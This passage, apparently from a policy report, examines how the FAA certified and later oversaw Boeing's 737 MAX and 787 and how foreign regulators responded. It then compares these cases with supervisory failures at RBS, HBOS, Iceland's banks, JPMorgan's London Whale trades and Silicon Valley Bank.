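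The main rival explanation is that Boeing concealed information from the FAA, and a criminal case supports it. In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, but agreed to postpone prosecution and drop the charge if Boeing kept to the terms of an agreement. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it as compensation to airlines, and admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. The two learned in about November 2016 that MCAS could operate at low speed, and they did not tell the group. The FAA then left MCAS out of its report on pilot training.

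The Justice Department said in the agreement that the misconduct was not pervasive at Boeing and that senior managers had not facilitated it. Prosecutors charged only one person, one of the two pilots, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022. The department also noted that other Boeing employees had told different FAA officials, those responsible for airworthiness, about the wider use of MCAS. The deception therefore helps explain why pilots received no training on MCAS, but not why the FAA approved a system that depended on one sensor. Boeing's silence about the 2012 test and its description of MCAS as a minor addition better explain the approval. The House committee found that Boeing was not legally required to disclose the test.

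FAA managers sometimes overruled their own engineers. In one case described by the House committee, managers sided with Boeing against the agency's technical experts over lightning protection on the 787. The managers were unwilling to act on their engineers' advice, and hiring more engineers would not have prevented this, since managers could have overruled them too. Such overruling does not explain the MCAS approval well, because FAA engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after the first crash and so were in no position to object to it in 2016. Being overruled before could still have discouraged them from looking for problems, and 34% of respondents to the FAA's 2020 draft survey gave fear of retribution as one reason employees do not report safety issues.

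According to the Special Committee, Congress had also pushed the FAA to delegate more, through laws passed in 2012 and 2018. Only the 2012 law could have affected the MAX. The FAA could still keep any certification plan it chose, so the law cannot explain the decision to delegate MCAS, but it may have affected the atmosphere in which officials made that decision. The inspector general found that engineers in the oversight office worked in an organisational culture "driven by the demand to meet certification schedules".

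Another explanation is that officials checked whether the MAX complied with the rules instead of whether it was safe. The FAA's rule for changed products focuses review on new parts and the parts they affect. JATR found that this worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their combined effect or how the crew would cope. The Special Committee found that FAA rules did not require anyone to test MCAS for combined mechanical and human failures. The FAA had adopted some of its assumptions, such as the four-second pilot reaction time, long before and had not checked them since. A larger staff applying the same rules might have reached the same result.

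Even so, competent officials could have challenged some of the compliance work, as two of JATR's examples show. To meet the limit for a hazardous failure, a probability of one in ten million, Boeing multiplied the chance that MCAS would fail by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight envelope. This method would pass a system with a failure probability of one in ten thousand. The panel said the method was not standard and that the guidance behind the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing flight tests. Boeing also had to show that pilots could control the aircraft after three seconds of unwanted stabiliser movement. It used a speed of 0.2 degrees a second, giving 0.6 degrees, although MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, which would have given about 0.8. To notice either problem, officials needed access to the calculation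 and enough skill to question it.

### The case for delegation

Delegation has coincided with a large improvement in safety. The Special Committee reported that the fatality rate for US airlines fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. Older forms of delegation were in use throughout that period, and the ODA programme was in full use for the second half. The committee called delegation an "appropriate and effective" tool and warned that dismantling it could endanger those gains. It supported delegation for much the same reasons the FAA had given for the ODA programme, which were workload and access to the industry's technical knowledge.

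The safety record is good evidence against the claim that delegation regularly produces dangerous aircraft. It is weaker evidence that delegation made flying safer, since training, air traffic control and maintenance improved over the same years. The record also leaves out both MAX crashes, because they involved foreign airlines. The US measure for 2019 covers the months when they happened, but its rate of 0.6 implies only about six deaths among roughly a billion passengers.

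JATR took no position on whether the ODA system is desirable. It said that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator is sufficiently involved, but that the FAA had not been in this case. The House committee went further and found that excessive delegation to Boeing had eroded the FAA's ability to oversee the company. The evidence on MCAS fits JATR's more cautious view better, because the FAA had begun to lose track of the system while it still controlled the relevant plans. In 2013 Boeing planned to present MCAS as a minor addition, and in March 2016 it redesigned the system. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to see why it should keep control.

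The Special Committee also defended the decision to treat the MAX as a modified 737. It asked nearly everyone it interviewed whether applying for an entirely new certificate would have produced a safer aircraft, and reported that the experts consistently said no. Many of those experts worked for the FAA or the industry, so they had an interest in the answer. But their reasoning is somewhat persuasive, because most of the extra work would have gone into re-examining parts that had flown safely for years.

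### Which requirement failed

The clearest failure was that information did not reach the people who needed it. The FAA did not learn of the ten-second test or the authorized representatives' concerns, and the officials responsible for training did not know about the redesign. Boeing also discovered in August 2017 that a cockpit alert meant to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft. It planned to delay the fix until 2020, with an authorized representative's consent, and kept delivering aircraft without telling the FAA or the airlines. It had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault by the time of the Lion Air crash.

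The FAA also lacked expertise, though it is harder to say how much this contributed. The oversight office was small, some of its engineers were inexperienced, and the FAA had few specialists in how pilots behave. This expertise gap probably widened the information gap, because the FAA relied on Boeing to point out what was important and did not ask enough questions of its own. The record does not show whether a stronger office would have asked about MCAS in time, since its staff would have had to notice a system that Boeing was presenting as routine.

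The FAA had most of the authority it needed. It could keep any part of the certification work instead of delegating it, demand more analysis or refuse the certificate. But Boeing did not have to volunteer its internal documents on MCAS, and JATR found that the company could change many operating procedures on its own because the FAA did not formally approve the manual that contained them.

The best evidence from before the crashes about the FAA's willingness to enforce its requirements concerns a different system. Most modern airliners have a display that ranks faults by urgency, so that pilots facing several alarms know which to handle first. The FAA exempted the MAX from this requirement after Boeing argued that installing the display would be impractical and expensive. Officials knew the benefit they were giving up, and the House committee thought the display might have reduced the confusion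 in both cockpits.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA could no longer claim that it didn't know about MCAS. Nine days after the crash, it ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for unwanted stabiliser movement. An FAA analysis in December 2018 estimated that without a permanent fix, the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. FAA staff were also writing a report on the flaws they had found in Boeing's safety assessment. Managers were still reviewing the report when the Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed, and they then left it unfinished because they considered it "overtaken by events". The FAA grounded the MAX three days after that crash, when China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

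## Aircraft certification since the crashes

After the crashes, Congress rewrote the law on certification and the FAA took some work back from Boeing. Foreign regulators, which had accepted the FAA's approval of the MAX, examined the aircraft themselves before letting it fly again. Comparing certification before and after 2019 can therefore give a rough idea of how well these attempts to close the information and expertise gaps have worked.

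### What Congress changed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, whose disclosure rule covers almost exactly what Boeing had played down about MCAS. A company that makes large airliners must now tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command, including how it can fail. It must also disclose any failure it expects to be hazardous or catastrophic, and any handling problem that would break the rules if software did not correct it. Boeing had no legal duty to disclose the 2012 simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond. Under the act, it would have had to explain how MCAS worked and how it could fail, though it might still have argued that one pilot's experience did not represent the company's view of the risk.

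Disclosure alone might not have been enough, because some FAA staff already knew about the low-speed version of MCAS in 2016 and the agency still missed its importance. The act therefore also changed who does the checking. The FAA may no longer delegate the review of a system's safety assessment until its own staff have examined the assumptions about how pilots will behave, such as Boeing's assumption that they would respond to MCAS within four seconds. The agency must also approve individual members of a manufacturer's ODA unit and assign its own specialists to advise them. This partly reverses the 2005 reform, under which officials supervised the unit as a whole instead of its individual members. If Downer is right that officials need to know which engineers to trust, this change should help. Congress also authorised $27 million a year for three years to recruit and keep engineers, inspectors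 and specialists in human factors.

Another part of the act forbids a manufacturer's managers to interfere with unit members. Such interference was already a well-known problem. HSToday reported that in 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two FAA cases involving alleged pressure on unit members.

The FAA was slow to put the new protection into practice, according to *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), an audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general. The agency told companies how to report interference in September 2022, and Boeing took another nine months to publish procedures that met the requirements. Boeing then began notifying the FAA of allegations within seven days, down from an average of almost six months, but it still left out details the FAA needed to judge them. Of the 34 allegations the audit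 covered, the FAA had closed 14 after an average of 335 days and had been reviewing the other 20 for an average of more than 454 days, which is too slow to be much help to an inspector whose manager wants an aircraft delivered that week.

Congress also backed down on one of the act's requirements, exempting two new versions of the MAX. The act barred the FAA, from the end of 2022, from certifying any new airliner without the modern display that ranks faults by urgency, which the FAA had excused the MAX from carrying. Boeing had not finished certifying the two versions by then, and it argued that pilots would be confused if some versions of the MAX had the display and others did not. In return for the exemption, Congress required Boeing to add a further source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence false stall warnings.

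### Staff and unfinished reforms

The number of FAA staff overseeing Boeing has grown, but the published figures are hard to compare. At the time of the MAX inquiries, the office that oversaw Boeing's certification work had fewer than 50 staff. In 2023 Billy Nolen, then the FAA's acting head, told Congress that about 107 full-time staff were overseeing Boeing, up from 82 in earlier years. That is a 30% increase, but these totals cover more than that one office, and they don't show how many of the new staff could have questioned the design of a flight control system.

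Other parts of the FAA are still short of staff. Behm (2026), in *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities*, told a House subcommittee that 33% of inspector posts were vacant at the FAA office responsible for United Airlines. The agency sometimes inspected remotely where an inspector would usually need to be present. These inspectors oversee airline maintenance and do not certify designs, so their shortage is only indirect evidence about certification. But it suggests the FAA still has trouble filling technical jobs.

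In June 2026, more than five years after its 2021 audit, the DOT OIG still listed two of the audit's 14 recommendations as open. Both address weaknesses that had affected MCAS. The auditors want the FAA to update its rule for changed products so that the rule deals properly with new technology in old aircraft. They also want the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need, which two Boeing pilots had deceived, to formally document its approvals and flight tests.

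New Boeing designs have taken a long time to win approval. In autumn 2026, Airways' *Boeing Taps Ackerman to Review Aircraft Certification* reported that Boeing had asked Doug Ackerman to review its certification processes, with more approval work ahead for the 737-10 and the 777-9. Boeing originally planned to deliver the 777-9 in 2020. Harder questions from the FAA could cause such delays, but so could technical faults and poor submissions from Boeing.

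### The task the FAA took back

The FAA's most visible step was to take back from Boeing's ODA unit the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for new aircraft of two models. Unlike a type certificate, an airworthiness certificate covers one aircraft and confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to operate. The FAA took over this work for the 737 MAX in November 2019 and for the 787 in February 2022, when Boeing was having serious problems with production quality.

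This did not address the cause of the MAX crashes. The flaw in MCAS was part of the approved design, so an FAA inspector checking each new MAX against that design would have passed the aircraft.

In 2023, the FAA came close to letting Boeing issue the certificates again. That August, after more than 900 inspections, the officials who oversaw Boeing's production asked their superiors to approve the change. The official who drafted the request described a steady improvement in quality. But when the DOT OIG analysed the same official's data on the 737, it found that the average number of problems per inspection had risen by 0.091 a month, or nearly three over the 32 months to July 2023. The FAA had inspected only three 787s before the request, too few to show any trend.

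The count may have risen because inspectors became better at finding faults, not because the aircraft were getting worse, but a rising count does not support the claim of steady improvement. The FAA also told the auditors that it had criteria for returning the work, but could not produce any. The managers who wanted to return the work did not know that colleagues were investigating allegations of pressure on Boeing's unit members, although some FAA managers thought that pressure was most likely at this final inspection. The agency had people who could have analysed the figures and people who knew about the allegations, but it did not bring them together.

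### The door plug on flight 1282

Senior officials had not yet approved the request when a door plug blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 on 5 January 2024. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening where some airlines have an extra exit. The plane, operating as Alaska Airlines flight 1282, had recently left Portland, Oregon, and was climbing through about 14,830 feet. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, and the crew landed safely.

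The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, traced the blowout to four missing bolts. As the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) explains, it happened in these steps:

1. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had to repair rivets next to the plug. Someone opened it to give them access, which meant removing the bolts.
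2. Boeing's procedure required a removal record, which would have led to an inspection once the plug was back in place. Nobody created one.
3. Someone closed the plug without the bolts. No worker with experience of these plugs was on duty when it was opened or when it was closed, and nobody inspected the work.
4. The plug moved upwards by fractions of an inch on later flights, until it slipped free of the fittings that held it in.

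For at least ten years, Boeing's workers had not properly followed the procedure for removing parts. The FAA had accepted Boeing's attempts to correct this, but they did not work. The NTSB named Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight as the probable cause and the FAA's ineffective surveillance and audit planning as a contributing factor. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the deficiencies "should have been evident" to both Boeing and the FAA, CBS News reported.

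Boeing delivered this aircraft in October 2023, when only FAA employees could issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX. The FAA's own final check therefore failed to catch the missing bolts. Moving a check from a company's employees to the regulator does not help much if the fault is already hard to see by the time the regulator looks.

Anyone can understand that a door plug needs its bolts without specialist engineering knowledge, so this was mainly a failure of inspection. People at Boeing knew of problems with MCAS that they did not report to the FAA, but Boeing had no record that anyone had opened the plug. A rule requiring companies to disclose what they know would therefore not have revealed this fault. However, the FAA could have learned that workers kept failing to make such records.

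The DOT OIG found that the FAA was poor at spotting such patterns because of how its inspectors chose and recorded what they checked. The agency did far more audits than its policy required, carrying out more than 300 of Boeing and its suppliers in three years when the requirement was 54. But inspectors chose what to look at based on their own experience and current activity on the factory floor, and they usually inspected during the first shift on a weekday. Their database recorded a process only if they found something wrong with it, so nobody could use it to tell which of the more than 6,800 final assembly processes on the 737 and 787 the FAA had never checked.

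Inspectors also tended to treat repeated problems as separate ones. At the 737 factory, they recorded 107 breaches of the rules on inspection and testing but classed only three as systemic. They called a problem with work instructions isolated even though Boeing used the same instructions on every aircraft. When a breach was classed as isolated, the FAA did not make Boeing look for its root cause. Boeing said the root cause of repeated breaches at one supplier was "institutionalized inertia in the inherited legacy build process mindset". The FAA accepted this explanation at least three times, and then approved changes to inspections that did not address the mindset.

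A lack of expertise explains some of this. A senior FAA official told the auditors that new inspectors often have narrow experience and choose to audit the areas they already know. Boeing kept data that could have shown which areas and shifts at its 787 factory had to redo the most work, but the FAA's inspectors did not ask for it. Someone trained in statistics or quality control probably would have. The agency needed people who could work out where to look, and hiring more engineers who could judge a flight control system such as MCAS would not have supplied that skill.

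The 787 is a second example. Boeing requires a supplier to inspect an early part from its production line against every design requirement, to prove that the process works. Only one of the aircraft's seven main fuselage sections had passed such an inspection, and it was also the only one with no reported manufacturing errors. One supplier did its first such inspection on the 534th section it made. The FAA manager in charge of 787 production had not known that any inspections were missing. Seven sections are too few to prove that the inspections would have prevented the errors, but the FAA could have discovered that they were missing by asking to see the paperwork.

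An expert panel required by the 2020 act reported seven weeks after the blowout, but it had started work before the accident and did not investigate it. The panel found that Boeing's senior managers and its other employees saw the company's safety culture differently. Boeing had reorganised its ODA unit to protect the unit's members. The panel thought this had made retaliation against them harder but still possible, for example through decisions on pay. By the DOT OIG's count, the panel made 15 findings and 31 recommendations on Boeing's safety culture, its safety management system and the FAA's ability to oversee that system.

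A safety management system is a company's formal process for finding and reducing hazards before they cause an accident. Boeing promised the FAA in 2015 that it would set one up. By the time of the 2024 audit, the FAA had audited Boeing's system once, in June 2021, six months after Boeing introduced it. Boeing managed breaches found in its factories in a separate quality system that did not feed into the safety management system, which therefore missed many of them.

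The FAA scrutinized Boeing more closely after the blowout. In a special audit in January and February 2024, it recorded 23 cases in which Boeing employees had not followed a process or were not proficient in it, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024). The FAA also capped MAX production at 38 a month. The cap was a blunt measure, but the FAA could enforce it without understanding every process in the factory.

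### Giving the work back

In September 2025, the FAA announced that Boeing could again issue airworthiness certificates for some aircraft, alternating weeks with the agency's own inspectors (FAA, 2025). The agency returned the rest of this authority to Boeing in July 2026 (FAA, 2026).

| From | Who issued certificates for new 737 MAXs | Who issued them for new 787s |
|---|---|---|
| 26 November 2019 | FAA | Boeing |
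| 15 February 2022 | FAA | FAA |
| 29 September 2025 | Boeing and FAA, in alternate weeks | Boeing and FAA, in alternate weeks |
| 20 July 2026 | Boeing | Boeing |

The alternating weeks were a better test than anything the FAA had used in 2023. If Boeing's inspectors were more lenient, or under pressure to approve aircraft, they should have reported fewer problems in their weeks than the FAA found in its own. The agency said eight months of data showed comparable results, but its announcement included no figures and did not mention the specific, measurable criteria the inspector general had asked for in 2024. Boeing also knew the FAA was comparing the two sets of results, so its managers had a strong incentive not to pressure the inspectors during the trial, and that incentive is weaker now that the trial is over.

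The FAA's main argument for returning the work was that its inspectors could spend more time on earlier stages of production. Flight 1282 supports this argument. An inspector who saw the open plug on the factory floor could have asked for the removal record, whereas one who saw only the finished aircraft had much less evidence of a problem. The change helps only if the FAA uses the freed time this way and selects its inspections more carefully than before.

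The agency has also relaxed its limit on production, which had reached 47 aircraft a month by the summer of 2026 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). Higher output brings back some of the schedule pressure that the limit had reduced.

There are still signs of trouble. Two weeks before announcing the alternating weeks, the FAA proposed a $3.1 million penalty for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a unit member to approve a MAX that the member believed did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. Boeing has since paid, according to *Boeing’s $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* (Ryan, 2026). *FAA Orders 787 Inspections Over Missing Boeing Records* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency ordered inspections of 787s in November 2026 because records of some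 production checks were missing, which raised the possibility that lightning could ignite a fuel tank.

The inspector general opened another audit the same month. It will examine the FAA's newly revised method of assessing risk at manufacturers and how the agency checks their control of suppliers, according to the German news article *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen* (2026). In 2024 the auditors found that the FAA had no complete list of Boeing's suppliers, a gap they first reported in 2008.

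### Regulators that had relied on the FAA

An airliner needs approval in every country whose airlines register it. After the first country certifies it, the others accept most of that regulator's findings and check only selected points, such as new features or areas where their own rules differ, a process called validation. This avoids much duplicated work, but a flaw that the FAA misses will usually pass elsewhere too. A country that relied on another's tests of an AI model would run the same risk.

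Regulators around the world had let the MAX into service by validating the FAA's certification, but within three days of the second crash several had grounded it before the FAA did. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union followed on 12 March, when the FAA was still saying it had found no basis for a grounding. Canada acted on 13 March, a few hours before the United States. Brazil's civil aviation agency, ANAC, suspended flights the same day, although the only Brazilian airline with the aircraft had stopped using it on 11 March, according to ANAC (2019).

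These regulators acted before the FAA even though the FAA knew far more about MCAS, which it had been studying since the Lion Air crash. They were willing to act on two similar crashes within five months, while the FAA wanted data that linked the two. They also had less to lose, since none of them had certified the original design or had Boeing as its largest manufacturer.

Brazil's regulator, ANAC, has a claim to have done better before the crashes. It said in March 2019 that its evaluation of the MAX, published in January 2018, had identified differences from earlier 737s and required pilots to receive training on MCAS. Airlines had to prove they had provided this training before they could fly the aircraft. ANAC's *Operational Evaluation Report* (2021) confirms that a team of three evaluated the training in Miami in October 2017 and that the original report was dated 10 January 2018, nine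 months before the Lion Air crash.

The regulator's own documents therefore support the story, but only partly. ANAC made the 2019 statement just after the second crash, when it had reason to present its work favorably. The 2021 report is a revised edition whose section on MCAS covers the redesigned software, so it cannot confirm how much information the 2018 edition gave pilots. Knowing that MCAS existed also did not mean knowing that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly, and Brazil allowed the aircraft to fly with both faults. Still, the size of the regulator evidently did not decide whether pilots had to learn about MCAS, since a three-person team put it on the list of required topics while the much larger FAA agreed to leave it out.

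Regulators then had to decide whether Boeing had fixed the aircraft. The new version of MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors, activates only once for each high reading and can no longer overpower the pilots. Besides the usual certification staff, the FAA used a board of specialists from NASA and elsewhere in government who had not worked on the MAX. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) lists 11 items that Boeing or the FAA had to settle before the aircraft could return to service. One was a possible failure in the flight control computer's processor and memory, found in simulator tests, which led Boeing to add monitoring software. Another was an error in Boeing's analysis of how the stabiliser might run away at low altitude.

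The board's work is some of the best evidence that skilled outsiders add something, since its members demanded more analysis from a company that already had every reason to be careful. But the board spent many months on one system, even though two crashes had already shown where to look. No regulator could give every system on a new airliner the same attention.

In 2019 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) told the FAA that it would approve the design changes itself, rather than leave this to the FAA, and carry out a wider review of the flight controls. It also said it would need to be satisfied that investigators understood the accidents and that pilots were properly trained. EASA and Canada's regulator made their own test flights in 2020. According to ANAC, the two regulators joined it and the FAA that September to evaluate the new software, the revised emergency checklists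 and the training.

The four regulators reached similar conclusions at different times. The FAA cleared the MAX on 18 November 2020. Brazil cleared it a week later, after what ANAC (2020) called "a long independent work", but AVweb's *Brazil Clears 737 MAX For Flight* reports that it adopted the FAA's directive. Canada and EASA followed in January 2021 and added their own requirements. Both let pilots disable the device that shakes the control column to warn of a stall if a faulty sensor has set it off, because the noise and vibration had distracted the crews in the crashes. EASA also got Boeing to agree to develop another source of angle-of-attack data, an improvement that Congress later required.

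These additions were useful but modest, and none of the reviews overturned the FAA's judgement that the redesigned aircraft was safe. That may be because the FAA had done its work well this time. The regulators also shared test results and discussed them for more than a year, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent conclusions would have been.

### Judging the reforms by accidents

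Crashes of badly certified airliners are too rare to show within a few years whether the reforms worked. Suppose that flaws a regulator should have caught used to cause one fatal crash every five years on average, and that the reforms halved the rate. The probability of five years without such a crash would then be about 61%, compared with about 37% without the reforms. Without the reforms, the probability of no such crash would fall to 5%, the level at which researchers usually start to reject chance as an explanation, only over a period of 15 years.

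The effect of any one reform cannot be isolated because too much else changed at the same time. Airlines flew less during the pandemic, Boeing lost experienced workers, and the FAA limited production while increasing inspections. If Boeing's aircraft have improved since January 2024, slower production may have contributed as much as better oversight. The blowout also does not prove that the 2020 act failed, because most of the act dealt with how the FAA approves designs, and no airliner designed from the start under the new rules has yet entered service.

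## What inquiries into bank failures found about supervisors

Inquiries in Britain, Iceland and the United States found that bank supervisors had usually had some warning and could often have demanded changes. Supervisors write to a bank's directors about its weaknesses, rate its management and meet its staff many times a year, so when a bank gets into trouble, investigators can read what supervisors knew beforehand and compare it with what they did.

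### Light supervision in Britain

The Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) had 226,400 employees and operated in more than 50 countries at the end of 2007. On 7 October 2008 it could no longer fund itself, and the Bank of England gave it emergency loans. The government then put in £45.5 billion of capital to prevent its collapse. Its supervisor was the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which oversaw both the soundness of British banks and their treatment of customers. The agency's own inquiry, the FSA's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011), gives the size of the team it had assigned to the bank:

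| Date | Staff on the RBS team |
|---|---|
| January 2005 | 7 |
| October 2006 | 7.5 |
| September 2007 | 5 |
| October 2007 | 4.5 |
| October 2008 | 7 |
| June 2011 | 23 |

The figures for 2007 and 2008 are half the headcount of a team that supervised both RBS and Barclays. The FSA had formed it in February 2007 by merging the two banks' teams under a policy of "fewer, better staff". The team was at its smallest in October 2007, when RBS led a group of banks in buying ABN AMRO, a very large Dutch bank. One supervisor had covered investment banking at both RBS and Barclays but left in September 2007. A colleague did the job on top of other duties for the seven months it took the FSA to find a replacement.

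How much skill the team lacked is less clear. FSA managers called it strong and experienced, though stretched, and the inquiry found no sign that the FSA had refused the team's requests for specialists. But the inquiry concluded that the FSA's frontline teams in general had too little skill or experience in the matters that decide whether a bank survives, such as capital, funding and loan quality.

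In 2006 and 2007, many of the FSA's experts on bank risk spent their time deciding whether banks could use internal models under Basel II. A bank the size of RBS could have more than a hundred models to review. The FSA later concluded that this work had not made any major bank significantly safer, because Basel II did not require enough capital overall. At the end of 2007, RBS's best-quality capital was about 2% of its risk-weighted assets, by the stricter definition that regulators adopted after the crisis. The post-crisis rules would require at least 9.5%.

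In 2005, RBS's supervisors warned the bank about one of its main risks, the size and rapid growth of its commercial property lending. They considered capping its commercial lending, but decided that growth targets were a matter for the bank's managers and board. Instead, they asked RBS to test how it would cope with a severe downturn. RBS appears to have made little progress with the tests, and the supervisors did not reconsider a cap. They had also shown the chief executive a draft of their 2005 letter before sending it to the board, and accepted a change that may have weakened the warning about corporate lending.

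From 2006 the FSA offered a "regulatory dividend", meaning lighter supervision, to companies that cooperated and seemed well run. RBS received it in 2006 and 2007, and the number of issues the FSA wanted it to address fell from 42 in 2005 to 16 in 2007. The FSA's 2007 letter to RBS, sent shortly after the bank bought ABN AMRO, did not mention the risks of the purchase. RBS had made its bid after receiving little more private information about ABN AMRO than "two lever arch folders and a CD". The bank did not need the FSA's approval for the deal, but Adair Turner, the FSA's chairman in 2011, thought the agency could arguably have blocked it by less direct means if it had been determined to.

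Politicians had encouraged this restraint. In May 2005 Gordon Brown, then the finance minister, promised regulation with "not just a light touch but a limited touch". When Prime Minister Tony Blair complained that month that the FSA was holding back business, its chairman wrote to reassure him and mentioned that the team supervising HSBC, another of the country's largest banks, had only six staff. The FSA's board saw the letter and did not object. Only one of the 61 major topics the board discussed between January 2006 and July 2007 concerned the soundness of banks. The FSA had few supervisors partly because neither its leaders nor the government wanted close supervision.

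More contact with banks would not have been enough to prevent their failure. The FSA held only eight scheduled supervisory meetings with Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that needed rescuing in September 2007, in the two and a half years before the crisis. But RBS failed even though the FSA had held 511 meetings with it since 2005, including 119 scheduled supervisory meetings.

HBOS, Britain's largest mortgage lender for most of the period, needed emergency loans six days before RBS did. It sought a 15–20% share of each of its main markets, lent heavily on commercial property and relied on market borrowing that could dry up quickly. The FCA and PRA, which replaced the FSA, published *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015) seven years later. It found that the FSA had not appreciated the full extent of the bank's risks, had put too few resources into supervising it and had trusted its managers too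 much. Andrew Tyrie, the MP who chaired the House of Commons Treasury Committee, said the FSA had left supervision of HBOS to a few "relatively junior staff", according to The Independent's *HBOS collapse was the result of a catalogue of FSA failures*.

Officials presenting the findings at the Bank of England's *HBOS Report Press Conference* (2015) also blamed weak international standards on capital and funding, which, together with the light-touch approach, had left supervisors without the tools they needed. The UK Parliament's *An accident waiting to happen*, which summarises a parliamentary commission's earlier and less forgiving findings, compares the FSA of 2004 to 2007 to a dog barking up the wrong tree.

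HBOS is also an exception to the usual assumption that a company understands its own business better than its regulator does. The FCA and PRA found that the bank's board knew too little about banking, and that the bank either missed the risks it was taking or did not fully understand them. A disclosure rule would not have revealed a danger that the bank had missed. Supervisors could have found it only by analysing the loans themselves.

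### A small supervisor in Iceland

Iceland's three largest banks, Glitnir, Landsbanki and Kaupthing, collapsed in the same week as RBS. Their combined assets were roughly ten times the country's annual output, so Iceland could not afford to rescue them as Britain rescued RBS. Parliament appointed a Special Investigation Commission made up of a Supreme Court judge, the parliamentary ombudsman and an economist. It reported in April 2010.

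The commission found that the banks had grown about twentyfold in seven years. The Financial Supervisory Authority (FME), which had only a few dozen staff, grew far more slowly. It also lost experienced employees it had trained to the banks as its own work became harder. Bond and Glode's model predicts such losses in a boom, with an agency's most skilled staff leaving first.

Much of the work of supervising Iceland's banks required investigative skills more than mathematics. The banks had lent heavily to their own main shareholders and to companies connected with them. Banking rules limit how much a bank may lend to any one group of connected borrowers, because the group's failure could bring down the bank. To enforce the limit, supervisors have to work out which companies belong together, and Iceland's leading investors owned theirs through chains of holding companies.

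The banks' capital was also weaker than it looked. They had lent money to people who used it to buy the banks' own shares, often with little security except the shares. If the bank got into trouble, the shares would lose their value and the borrower would not be able to repay, so capital raised this way would disappear just when the bank needed it. The commission estimated that such arrangements accounted for more than a quarter of the three banks' capital in mid-2008. That August, less than two months before the collapse, the FME announced that the banks had passed its stress tests.

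The FME found some breaches of the rules. It had legal powers to set deadlines and impose penalties, but the commission found that it often failed to use them and let cases drag on. The commission judged that the head of the FME, the governors of the central bank and several ministers had been negligent.

More staff would have helped the FME trace the connected loans, but perhaps not in time. The commission thought the authorities needed to start shrinking the banks by 2006 to have a chance of avoiding the collapse. Shrinking Iceland's most successful industry during a boom was a political decision, and a supervisor with a few dozen staff was poorly placed to force it on the government.

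### The London Whale

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely borrowers are to default. The London traders responsible worked for the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits the bank had not lent out. Other traders called one of them the "London Whale" because his positions were so large. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined the losses in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

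One of the bank's main measures of the danger was value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should rarely exceed over a given period. If a portfolio's one-day value at risk is $100 million at 95% confidence, the bank expects to lose more than that on about one trading day in twenty.

In January 2012, the Chief Investment Office's growing positions pushed the whole bank over its limit for value at risk. At the end of the month, the bank switched the office to a new model, which cut the office's reported value at risk from $132 million to $66 million even though the traders had not reduced their positions. The change brought the bank back under its limit, and the traders kept buying. The face value of the contracts in the portfolio tripled in the first three months of the year, from $51 billion to $157 billion.

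JPMorgan's investigation later found that employees had run the new model by manually copying figures between spreadsheets. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which is half as large. The error made markets look less volatile than they were and lowered the estimate of risk. In May the bank went back to the old model and restated the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

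JPMorgan's main supervisor was the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), an arm of the US Treasury, which had about 65 examiners working at the bank. The subcommittee found that the bank had kept the OCC poorly informed by leaving the portfolio out of some routine reports and giving inaccurate answers when the OCC asked about the trades in April 2012. But the OCC also asked no questions when the bank told it that it was over the risk limit and that a new model would sharply lower the risk figure. The OCC failed to notice when some monthly reports from the bank's investment office stopped arriving, and did not investigate as that office broke its various risk limits more than 330 times in four months.

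The information gap was therefore real, but it does not excuse the OCC. Examiners would have needed specialist knowledge to find the error in the formula, but they could have asked without it why measured risk had halved while the portfolio was growing. The OCC had also missed an earlier opportunity in 2010, when it told the office to document its investment decisions better. The head of the office objected strongly, and the OCC did not check whether the bank had complied.

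JPMorgan's experience shows why supervisors should be suspicious when a change of model brings a bank back within a risk limit. One case cannot show whether banks regularly choose models that understate their risks, but researchers have tested that question statistically.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed because interest rates rose, a danger that anyone who works in banking should understand. A bond pays a fixed rate of interest, so when new bonds pay more, investors will buy old ones only at a lower price. The price falls more if the bond has longer left to run. The bank had invested much of its depositors' money in long-term bonds with an average duration of 6.2 years, so each rise of one percentage point in interest rates would cut the bonds' value by about 6%.

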